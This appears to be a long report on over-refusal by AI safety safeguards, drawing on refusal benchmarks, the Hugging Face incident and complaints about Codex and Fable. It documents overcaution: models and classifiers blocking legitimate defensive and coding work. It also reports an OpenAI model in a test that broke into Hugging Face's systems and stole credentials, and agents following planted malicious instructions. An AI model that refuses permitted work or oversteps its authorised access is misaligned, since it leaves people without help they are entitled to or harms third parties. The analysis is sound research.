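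Agents' Last Exam reports separate pass rates for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone (22.8%) and those where Opus 4.8 took over (17.6%). The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty and does not measure how much the fallback lowered the pass rate.

The choice of how to count fallbacks still affected scores in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if the 23 of 267 tasks that involved a fallback count as failures. The difference implies that about 16 of those 23 tasks succeeded. A user who only wants working code would prefer the first score, while a researcher studying Fable 5.1 itself would need the second.

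### Ways of scoring a reply

A large test can produce hundreds of thousands of replies. Researchers sort them into answers and refusals using four main methods, often in combination.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss or miscount |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A program searches for phrases such as "I can't help" | Vague replies without such a phrase; good answers that happen to contain one |
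| Model graders | Language models compare the reply with the question | Wrong answers, missing details and errors that the graders share |
| Human graders | People read and label the replies | Gaps that only an expert would notice; most replies in a large test, for lack of time |
| Provider reason codes | A program reads the label that a company's API attaches to a block | Refusals that the model writes itself; blocks followed by a fallback |

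**Text-pattern matching** takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but its accuracy depends on how the models phrase their replies. Campbell and colleagues searched for expressions of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse, and counted a reply as a refusal if any pattern matched. One of their patterns matches "potentially malicious", which can also appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file.

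Campbell and colleagues checked their refusal-detecting patterns against 200 replies that three of the researchers had labelled by hand. The patterns marked 50% of the replies as refusals and the researchers marked 35%, with agreement on 80%. The patterns therefore wrongly flagged about 35 replies and missed about 5. Because of this overcounting, Campbell and colleagues call their published refusal rates upper bounds. At those rates, chance alone would produce agreement on half of the replies, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.60, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The size of the error may differ in the full data, where the patterns flagged only 12.2% of replies, compared with 50% in the sample.

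Weidener and colleagues had far better results with phrase matching. Their program looked for strong refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of a reply, which works well when a model refuses bluntly and at once. It agreed with a panel of model graders on 97.3% of 150 replies. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed.

**Model graders** can take the question into account. Marshall and colleagues had three small models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, vote on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. All three agreed about 96% of the time. But agreement does not prove that the grades are correct, especially if the graders were trained on similar data. These three also came from companies whose models were in the test. To avoid favouritism, Weidener and colleagues chose their main panel from companies whose models were not being judged by it.

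A model grader may also accept a reply that an expert would reject. Marshall and colleagues did not assess whether answers were accurate or complete, so a reply could count as helpful even if it was confidently wrong or left out the one detail the user needed.

**Human graders** with the right expertise can catch that omission, but they are slow. In BioTIER's main run, 52 models were each given 542 prompts ten times, which produced 281,840 replies. At a minute per reply, a single grader would need about 4,700 hours. Graders also disagree. Agreement was substantial but imperfect (a kappa of 0.80) even among the three researchers who labelled Campbell and colleagues' sample, who had designed the study.

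Provider reason codes are the most reliable evidence that a filter intervened. Anthropic's API gives a category for a block, such as "cyber" or "bio". But according to *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the category is missing if the refusal fits no named area. It is also missing when a fallback model answers, so researchers learn less about why the request was blocked.

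Testing software can also hide refusals. By default, the institute's software usually scores a refused task as zero, the same as a failed attempt, though researchers can set it to report an error instead. Anthropic's own coding tool recorded a switch to another model in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been scoring.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* used the stop codes or fixed messages that companies return to separate a filter's blocks from the model's own refusals, and counted each as a share of all attempts. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4%. Since only 60% of the tasks reached the model, it refused about one in fifteen of those. These runs don't show how the model would have responded to the blocked tasks.

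Weidener and colleagues' graders also assigned each refusal a reason, such as "safety policy" or "biosecurity concern", based on the text of the reply. These labels describe the explanation the user received, which may not be what triggered the block. A code from the provider, if correct, identifies the rule that the request triggered, but someone still has to judge whether the request deserved an answer.

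With any method, a single run is a weak measurement because a model's replies vary. *BioSecBench-Refusal* therefore runs each prompt three times, RefusalBench five times and BioTIER ten times. If a model refuses a prompt in four runs out of ten, the prompt counts as 0.4 of a refusal when runs are averaged, but as no refusal when the majority result is used. The system prompt also affects refusal rates. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their prompts, the refusal rates of the three models not made by Anthropic moved by between 26.7 and 86.7 percentage points. Companies also change their safeguards without renaming the model. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, the results for three had shifted by 12 to 28 points on the prompts that models should refuse.

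## Security work: defenders refused because they sound like attackers

*CyberSecEval 2*, published by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta in spring 2024, introduced a false refusal rate specific to cyberattacks. It measures how often models refuse "borderline" prompts, which sound malicious but are not, on subjects including defence. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but CodeLlama-70B, Meta's own coding model, refused 70%. Its extra caution had little benefit, because it refused requests for help with real attacks only about as often as the other leading models did.

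*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, reports that later test builders adopted the idea of measuring lost help alongside prevented harm. Bhatt and colleagues had made up their borderline prompts, but for *Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026), Campbell and colleagues used requests from people who were under attack.

### Defensive Refusal Bias

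The requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams keep a computer network running while professional attackers try to break in. Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one question and one answer. They tested three models from 2024 and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

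The researchers then used word lists to sort the prompts. One list contains eleven terms that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Another contains signs of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) or the competition's name. They used other lists to classify each prompt by type of task.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
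| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With stated authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without stated authorisation | 11.6% |
| With attack vocabulary and stated authorisation | 50.0% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening is a surprising top task because it is about as purely defensive as security work gets. It means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. Malware analysis is less surprising, since it covers questions like the hospital administrator's about persistence.

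In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) adds that the models seemed somewhat more likely to help when a student described damage already under way, but gives no rate. Campbell also calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and says vague replies would push the figure higher. In the paper, the 12.2% already includes vague replies and advice to consult a professional, so someone who read only the post would overestimate the problem.

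### How much the vocabulary explains

The paper's main result is that attack vocabulary makes a refusal 2.72 times as likely (30.5% versus 11.2%). The size of that effect is uncertain, partly because the text patterns the researchers used to detect refusals overcounted them. The patterns match warnings such as "could be used for", which are more likely to appear in a helpful answer about an exploit than in one about a firewall rule. Some of the gap may therefore come from the detector. The researchers expect the comparisons between groups to hold anyway, but that is a safe assumption only if false alarms are equally common across all prompts. Human labels for a few hundred replies of each kind would show whether they are.

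The prompts also differ in what they ask for. The neutral prompts are the other questions that students asked, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as "semantically equivalent" to those with attack terms. A student who writes "payload" is usually asking for something different from one who wants help with a password policy. To isolate the word's effect, the researchers would have to change the word while keeping the request the same, and they report no refusal rates for such a test.

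The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained a word from the list, and that those prompts account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals. Nearly nine in ten refusals therefore had some other cause, even if the listed words make refusal much more likely in the prompts that contain them.

Campbell and colleagues looked for that cause by training simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or stated authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refused prompts were also more likely to be close in meaning to other refused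 prompts. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts nearest to a refused prompt had been refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten nearest to an answered prompt.

The researchers conclude from this that the models refused many requests because the requests were close in meaning to harmful ones, not because they contained forbidden words. This explanation fits the evidence better than the headline does. It is also worse for the administrator, because her question about persistence is close in meaning to a request for malware however carefully she words it.

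The comparison between 0.827 and 0.572 exaggerates the difference, though. A word that appears in one prompt in twenty cannot predict most refusals, even if it triggers one every time, so a low score for the word list was almost guaranteed. Embeddings also reflect which words a text contains, including hundreds not on the list. The result rules out these eleven words as the main cause, but other words could still be responsible.

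Not every refusal was necessarily a mistake. Campbell and colleagues treat them all as wrongful because every prompt came from a sanctioned competition, but the models had only the text. In one request in the paper, a student wants a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. The student had an innocent reason, but many people would still want a model to hesitate.

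Even with these corrections, models were refusing real defenders in 2024, perhaps in somewhat fewer than one case in eight. How much this hurt the defenders is unknown. The paper's methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have been the most useful result, but the paper doesn't give it.

### Why saying "I'm authorised" did not help

Students who said they had permission were refused nearly twice as often as those who did not. Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive, since people rarely justify harmless requests. Or, because attackers often pose as security researchers in jailbreak attempts, the model may have learned to treat claims of permission as a warning sign.

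A simpler explanation is that people justify themselves when they know a request sounds bad, so the risky request causes both the justification and the refusal. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused prompts without the claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate on this set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Since the task stayed the same, this is better evidence than the raw comparison that the claims themselves increase refusals.

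The evidence is still thin. The published rates imply that fewer than 150 prompts stated any authorisation, so the drop amounts to about ten prompts. The 50% rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and authorisation also rests on about ten prompts. The researchers rewrote only prompts that a model had already refused. Models' answers vary from one run to the next, so some of these prompts would probably have got an answer on a second try without any rewriting, and the study did not control for this. In the one pair of prompts that the paper prints, the rewriting also changed the student's stated purpose.

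A November 2026 test suggests that giving background for a security request has no consistent effect across models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 tasks, adding four kinds of background to the requests: a course assignment, a job on a security team, a penetration test for a client, and a benchmark. Three models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful, answering between 37.0% and 50.7% of the safe requests instead of 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly became more lenient with risky requests, refusing between 20.8% and 50.6% of them instead of 54.5%. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so the smaller changes may be noise.

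Models may be right to ignore the claim, since an attacker can type it too, and three of the five roughly did so. Refusing more often in response to it makes sense only if liars use the phrase more often than honest people. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* sets stated intent aside and rates the requested content on five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm it could do, how much it helps defence, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex it is. Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, but as a signal from the surrounding system rather than a sentence in the prompt. Both approaches give little weight to what an unknown user types, as does verified access.

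### Current models refuse whole types of task

The three models in the Scale AI study are now two generations or more out of date. *CyberDualEval* covers ten recent ones and shows a different pattern of refusal. Saebo and colleagues took 430 pieces of software with known flaws and made three requests about each:

1. **Analysis**: find a flaw in the code and explain it.
2. **Proof of concept**: show with a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real.
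3. **Exploit**: turn the flaw into a working attack.

They class every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. A proof of concept can be either, since some only crash a program while others are nearly complete attacks. Three security experts rated each proof of concept on a four-point scale by how much work an attacker would still have to do. Splitting the scale in the middle left 157 classed as safe and 273 as risky. The experts' ratings fell on the same side of that split in 82.4% of comparisons, so even specialists with time to think sometimes disagree.

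Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning users can reach them only through a company's service. Five of these refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. This blocked all the risky requests but also all 157 safe demonstrations, which a defender may need to check whether a flaw affects her system or whether a patch worked. Overall, the five refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests.

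OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, reaching 0.724 on Youden's J, which Saebo and colleagues use under another name. A crude rule that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra behaved almost exactly like that rule, with five extra refusals. None of the seven closed models was much good at telling safer proofs of concept from riskier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer ones more often (93.0%) than the riskier ones (75.8%).

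Opus 5.5 was the strictest of the five on safe requests. It refused every request for a proof of concept, and its overall rate implies that it also refused nearly half of the requests for analysis. Those requests ask the model to find and explain a flaw, which is the basic task of a security audit. But Saebo and colleagues stopped the run and recorded a refusal as soon as a weaker model took over. A customer with fallback switched on might have received an answer from Opus 5, so the figure measures how often the safeguards stepped in, not how often a defender would have received no answer.

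Filters and fallbacks outside the model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, or 99.5%. This limits what the Scale AI study can explain about current products, because Campbell and colleagues were studying what safety tuning had taught three models to refuse. In November 2026, the refusals that defenders meet come mostly from a separate classifier set up by the company, and they seem to depend more on the type of task than on the choice of words. A company can change what such a classifier blocks without retraining its model.

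The three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai, refused 15 of their 3,870 requests in total and helped with nearly everything, including the exploits.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face, which has plenty of AI expertise and runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, ran into these safeguards during a real attack in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous system of AI agents broke in through the part of the platform that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend.

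The log of the agents' actions ran to more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had to work out from it what the attacker had reached, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. The company wanted language models to do most of the reading, and first tried leading commercial ones. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

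The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect. The switch also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

The students in the competition only used some of the same words as attackers, but Hugging Face had to paste in the attacker's actual commands, and rewording the request would not have removed them. A filter that looks only at content can hardly tell such a forensic investigation from an attack, because both contain the same commands.

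Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Others were less careful. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, citing the case as proof that limits on American models only make the country less competitive. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders cannot have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. His claim may still be true, but he has a commercial reason to make it because, as Forlini points out, his business is built on open models.

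Five days after the disclosure, the attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. It had been taking part in an internal security test. OpenAI maintains in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If that is right, commercial safeguards would have caught the break-in, but they also hindered the people who investigated it and cleaned up afterwards.

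The case shows that safeguards can block urgent and plainly legitimate work, but not how often this happens. Hugging Face does not name the models that failed, count the blocked requests or say how long it took to give up on them. It also doesn't say whether it had verified access with any of the providers.

Some security professionals have already adapted. Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at the training organisation SANS, recommends choosing between local and commercial models according to the task (DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*), although DeGrazia's own course is about local models. By late September, TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) was reporting that refusals had pushed makers of security products to combine several models and host open-weight ones themselves.

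### Do fewer refusals mean more finished work?

A refusal harms a defender only if it stops or slows the work. Two studies from 2026 examined this by comparing open-weight models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. Both studies ran the models as agents on security tasks in closed test environments.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested four pairs of models, each an original and an altered version, on 30 tasks. The altered versions of Google's Gemma 4 did much better than the originals, completing 14.0% of runs instead of 0.7% in one size and 10.7% instead of none in the other. Altered versions of Qwen and Llama did worse than their originals, at 2.0% against 5.3% and none against 3.3%. The run records show that the larger original Gemma model had not refused anything, so the altered version's gain did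 not come from fewer visible refusals. That altered version was also better at ordinary programming. The Gemma results are therefore weaker evidence against safety tuning than they first appear.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, made four such comparisons with newer models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The altered model did clearly better in only one, completing 36 of 120 tasks while the original completed 22. The other three comparisons showed no reliable difference. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no evidence linking the extra successes to refusals by the original model, but they searched only excerpts of the records.

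Refusals still matter in commercial services, where they can prevent any work from being completed. The five strict models in *CyberDualEval* finished no proofs of concept because their safeguards blocked every attempt. Recent open-weight models, by contrast, refuse so little security work that making them refuse less would hardly help.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos measured the effect on a more ordinary task by asking models to read about 80,000 simulated log records from a company network and judge whether they were real or artificial. The task uses much the same tools and reasoning as the first hours of an investigation. To complete it, a model had to write four reports, each from the viewpoint of a different kind of analyst.

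Safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts by Anthropic's Fable, even though the account had verified access. No setting produced all four reports, and Talos dropped the model from its comparison. Log analysis was the only task with no refusals in the Scale AI study, but that 2024 result is a poor guide to a 2026 product.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, produced complete sets of reports in all 30 of its rounds and took the top six places. Claude Sonnet 5 had no safeguard failures at its two lowest reasoning settings, then one, four and five as the setting rose. Longer work may give a filter more chances to be triggered. For this task, at least, whether the tool was usable depended on the choice of product and setting.

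### The "safety penalty"

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco makes a general argument from these frustrations. Few security teams can afford to build and run a leading model, so they rent one, and the provider decides what it will do. As models get better at security tasks, providers tighten the safeguards. Each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, even during an attack, when time is short. Attackers avoid these delays because they can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Open-weight models have also closed most of the gap in ability that once made the leading models' restrictions worth accepting.

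Bianco's remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that the defending organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. In practice, the organisation keeps a second model ready for when the first refuses, or uses one that does not refuse at all. He also advises teams to record how often their models refuse. Two days later, he wrote in the Cisco Talos newsletter that he does not oppose guardrails. He wants security teams to set their own, inside their own systems, and to be able to lift a particular one temporarily when someone with authority approves.

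The tightening and the blocked work that Bianco describes are real, but his claim about lost time has less evidence behind it. He gives no refusal rates of his own, and the study he cites for refusal bias is the one that used models from 2024. He writes that the switch to GLM 5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but the company mentions no delay in its disclosure and stresses how fast the analysis went. The Talos log test, published the same month, supports him on Fable, but GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record in it suggests that a team can sometimes avoid the problem by changing provider. Nobody has yet published a comparison of how long real incidents take to contain with and without the refusals, which his argument needs.

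The weakest part of Bianco's argument is the claim that refusals don't hinder attackers. He reports that state-backed hackers moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them from commercial services. They had been using the commercial models for a reason, so losing them was a setback. His argument is also in tension with itself, because defenders can switch to open-weight models too. If those models are now nearly as good as commercial ones, a defender who meets a refusal mainly needs the money and skill to run one. If they are clearly worse, the refusal hurts her more, but the safeguards also do more harm to every attacker they push towards those models.

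In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo and colleagues found that open-weight models completed 62% to 68% of the safe requests on tasks whose results could be checked automatically, more than any closed model. They led mainly because the closed models refused so often. When Opus 5.5 accepted a safe request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time. The requests it accepted may have been easier, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a defender who gives up on the strictest commercial model to avoid its refusals also loses some quality.

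Switching models also takes a fair amount of money and skill. Hugging Face could do it in the middle of an attack because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital with one computer administrator doesn't have that option and is likely to be limited to what its provider allows.

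## Code generation and software maintenance

Programmers who do no security work run into the same safeguards, because ordinary software handles the things attackers want. Suppose a programmer maintains a payroll website with a login page that processes passwords. Her tests log in as an ordinary employee and try to open a colleague's payslip, which the site should prevent. Once a month, the site collects everyone's bank details in a file and sends it to the bank. Someone who didn't know the code's purpose could mistake the tests for an attempt to get past access controls, and the monthly file for data theft.

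Fixing a security flaw looks even more like an attack, because a programmer usually tests the repair by feeding the program the input that used to break it. Willison (2026) quotes a description of this as the "find, fix, and test loop", along with the argument that removing a model's ability to do this would make it worse at fixing bugs. A classifier leaves the ability in place and blocks only some uses, but it still has to distinguish a programmer's test from an attacker's.

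Anthropic has since made its rule more specific. Fable 5.1, released in September, may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the version that computers run. Anthropic reasons that people who search compiled programs for flaws are more often attackers than people who search source code. The payroll programmer has her own source code, so the rule allows Fable 5.1 to check it.

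Coding agents, which are models with tools for reading files, changing them and running commands, add to the difficulty. If a programmer asks for a different button colour, the agent may open a file that also contains the code for resetting passwords, and Anthropic's classifiers check such files along with her message. This is justified because an agent acts with the programmer's own privileges, and a stranger can plant instructions in a bug report that it reads. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents without extra defences, and the models complied with 46% to 80% of requests to run malicious code.

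### Wrongly flagged programmers

Many public complaints concern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may pass flagged requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post from February, a user reports that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different. The user switched on the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that users had reported dozens of false positives on the public Codex issue tracker by the end of April. In a later article, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan identifies at least ten substantial reports from April to July, involving work such as server administration, maintenance of a local code repository, internal documentation and government software. One user reported that false flags had also blocked the identity check that was supposed to lift them.

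Vaughan suspects that the warnings are triggered by words such as "token", "payload" and "authorization", which web programmers write constantly and attackers also use. Vaughan believes that once enough of these words have built up in a session, later harmless commands look risky as well. This is a guess based on reports from users, who often did not know what had triggered the warning.

Three posts on OpenAI's developer forum show how little they had to go on:

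- In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of an ordinary web service asks which prompt caused a warning and which rule it broke. The developer points out that many programmers routinely build logins, exports, backups and administrative tools.
- The developer in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* could think of only one unusual recent project, an editor for web pages.
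- The team in *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* lost its account on 21 June 2026, and OpenAI rejected the appeal. The team had been scanning its own app and server for vulnerabilities.

The scanning case is harder to judge than the web page editor case. Vulnerability scanning is a standard part of releasing software, but many attacks also begin with it. OpenAI could not tell from the code who owned the server.

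One burst of false positives came from Codex's auto-reviewer, a second model that can approve or reject the agent's actions in place of the user. On 9 July, OpenAI released an update with new instructions for the reviewer. Vaughan reports that it then mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft. OpenAI restored the old version four days later and, in its release notes, blamed a "prompting regression". The reviewer is separate from the classifier that looks for cyberattacks, so the repair did not end the other complaints. According to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, false positives were still "a live issue" in late August.

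When OpenAI introduced the checks, it warned that they might occasionally flag work unrelated to security and asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command. It expected the checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and hoped that very few users would need to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a help page for API customers that covers the newer GPT-6 Cyber, still describes the safeguards as "being calibrated".

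Anthropic's Fable 5 drew similar complaints as soon as it came out in June. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, security specialist Matt Suiche said that a request to "write secure code" was enough to get a user moved to the weaker Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 treated it as security work instead of good programming practice. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, found that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to security, even a request to read a blog post.

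Fable 5's main security check uses a probe and a language model, so Suiche was probably wrong to think that the safeguard reacted to keywords. But a detector trained to recognise a subject can be as crude as a word list. If the rest of his account is right, the effect is perverse, because a programmer who asks for secure code gets a weaker model than one who doesn't mention security.

Anthropic conceded at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that the classifier it retrained that month flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

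In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for easy security improvements to a product he was building. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the work. He turned to open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the result.

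Anthropic's rules count secure coding and the patching of known flaws as benign, so if the engineer's account is complete, blocking the fix was a mistake. His other complaint is about finding out whether published attack code could work against his services. That means adapting an attack, which is much closer to what Anthropic blocks on purpose. He could have applied for verified access, but he objected to waiting several business days and handing over his passport or identity card.

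These cases show that safeguards can stop a one-line repair or flag a programmer who has done nothing unusual, but not how often this happens. People write posts when a tool fails them and seldom when it works, and the number of users who had no trouble is unknown. The accounts also give only the users' side, and a few may leave out whatever the classifier reacted to.

### SkillShield and other measurements

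Measured refusal rates are mostly much lower than the complaints suggest. Wu and colleagues built SkillShield, which adds security rules to the system prompt to protect coding agents. To check whether the rules also blocked legitimate work, they gave six models the descriptions of 731 harmless tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software repairs and additions. They counted a refusal only if the model declined on safety grounds.

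They first tried five existing defences. Two filter the user's request, one marks untrusted text so that the model won't follow instructions in it, and two check the agent's actions. None caused a safety refusal on any of the six models.

SkillShield's own results depended on how Wu and colleagues had produced the rules. They used a language model to write them in two ways:

- **Proactive rules** come from a collection of known attacks. They name concrete signs, such as a destructive command or the path of a sensitive file.
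- **Reactive rules** come from recorded cases in which an unprotected agent did something harmful. They describe broader warning signs, for example that a claim to be an administrator may be a trick.

The proactive rules caused refusals on an average of 0.11% to 0.14% of tasks, or about one task in 731. Most of the reactive rule sets did nearly as well, but one, written for a group of related threats, made the model Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the harmless tasks, or about 119. The proactive rules for the same threats made it refuse only two.

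Wu and colleagues explain that harmless tasks rarely contain the specific commands in the proactive rules but often show the broader signs in the reactive ones. For example, a programmer who mentions administrator rights usually has them.

The broader, reactive rules added little protection when each rule set covered a group of threats. Averaged over the six models, attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time under the reactive rules and 36.2% under the proactive ones. A single model accounted for this difference, and without it the proactive rules did better. When each rule set covered only one kind of threat, the reactive rules protected better, with 10.1% of attacks succeeding instead of 14.5%. But single-threat rules require someone to know in advance which threat to expect, which is seldom possible for a general coding agent.

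The zero for existing defences offers limited reassurance, because each model received only a task description and gave one reply. No model worked through a repository full of login code, where many of the complaints arose. The two defences that check actions also had very little to check in a single reply. The study did not include the classifiers around Codex or Fable 5, and did not measure whether the models could finish the tasks.

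The sample is also too small to rule out error rates that would matter in long tasks. A filter that wrongly flags one request in 1,000, independently each time, has about a 48% chance (0.999⁷³¹) of flagging none in a sample of 731.

In a smaller test with an actual agent, Anthropic gave Claude Code 61 harmless or dual-use tasks, such as testing websites for vulnerabilities, and ran each ten times. Mythos 5.1 helped in 98.4% of runs, Opus 5 in 99.7% and Sonnet 5 in 96.9%. The tests ran without the additional safeguards that users may encounter, so they show that the models' own safety tuning rarely prevents them from helping, even on tasks that sound like attacks. If programmers are blocked often, the classifiers are probably the cause.

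To evaluate the classifiers, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding and patching. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The company expected some users to see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

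Blocks can drive customers away as well as delay them. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the same tasks

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so comparing their scores gives an estimate of how much those safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic tested both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of attempts and Fable 5.1 in 55.8%. If the stricter safeguards caused the whole difference, they lowered the success rate by 5.1 percentage points, about one-twelfth of Mythos's rate.

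Chance could account for part of this gap. Anthropic made 660 attempts with Mythos 5.1 and 990 with Fable 5.1, and reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 2.5 points, so the true gap on these tasks could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points. Pure luck is unlikely, though, because the previous pair differed in the same direction, with Mythos 5 scoring 45% and Fable 5 scoring 42%.

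The choice of tasks matters more. Terminal-Bench 4.0 leans towards science and advanced engineering, including computational biology, physics simulation and speeding up graphics processors. Some of the lost points may come from safeguards on biology or AI development and be unrelated to passwords or bug fixes. The payroll programmer would probably lose less than 5.1 points, while someone who writes software for a virology laboratory could lose far more.

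Terminal-Bench is the only test for which Anthropic's summary table gives a separate Mythos score. For SWE-bench Pro, the source of SkillShield's harmless tasks, the table gives both versions a single score of 81.2%. Treating the Terminal-Bench gap as typical of all programming would therefore probably overestimate the performance loss.

In another respect the gap may understate the disruption, since the weaker model may still complete a task it takes over. Opus 5, which by then was receiving flagged biology requests, scored 52.3% on the same test, only 3.5 points below Fable 5.1, so many attempts could have switched models with little effect on the average. Anthropic's description of the test omits the number of attempts that switched, which would measure over-refusal better than the difference in scores.

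Even with its safeguards, which lowered its score by five points, Fable 5.1 scored almost 14 points higher than Fable 5 had three months earlier. At least on these tasks, programmers with access to only the general version gained much more from the upgrade than they lost to the safeguards.

### Why rare errors matter in long tasks

An agent may send hundreds of requests to a model during one task, and a classifier can check each of them. A person would hardly notice a false positive rate of 0.1% per request in a chat, but over 500 independent requests it gives about a 39% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The chance is about the same for 50 requests at a 1% rate.

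| False positive rate per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the risk of at least one false flag in a 500-step task below 5%, a classifier could wrongly flag only about one step in 10,000. SkillShield's test had 731 tasks, too few to show whether any defence was that accurate.

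The steps of a real task are not independent, however. Once an agent has opened the file with the password code, the text usually stays in the conversation, and the classifier may process it again at every later step. Some projects will therefore trigger the classifier repeatedly, while others never will.

Suppose that one project in 100 contains material that makes a classifier flag 10% of steps, while the other 99 never trigger it. The average rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of 500-step tasks are interrupted, each about 50 times. If the flags were spread evenly, 39% of tasks would be interrupted. Most programmers in this example would say that the safeguards never bother them, and a few would find the agent useless. The combination of low average rates and furious complaints fits this pattern better than it fits evenly spread errors.

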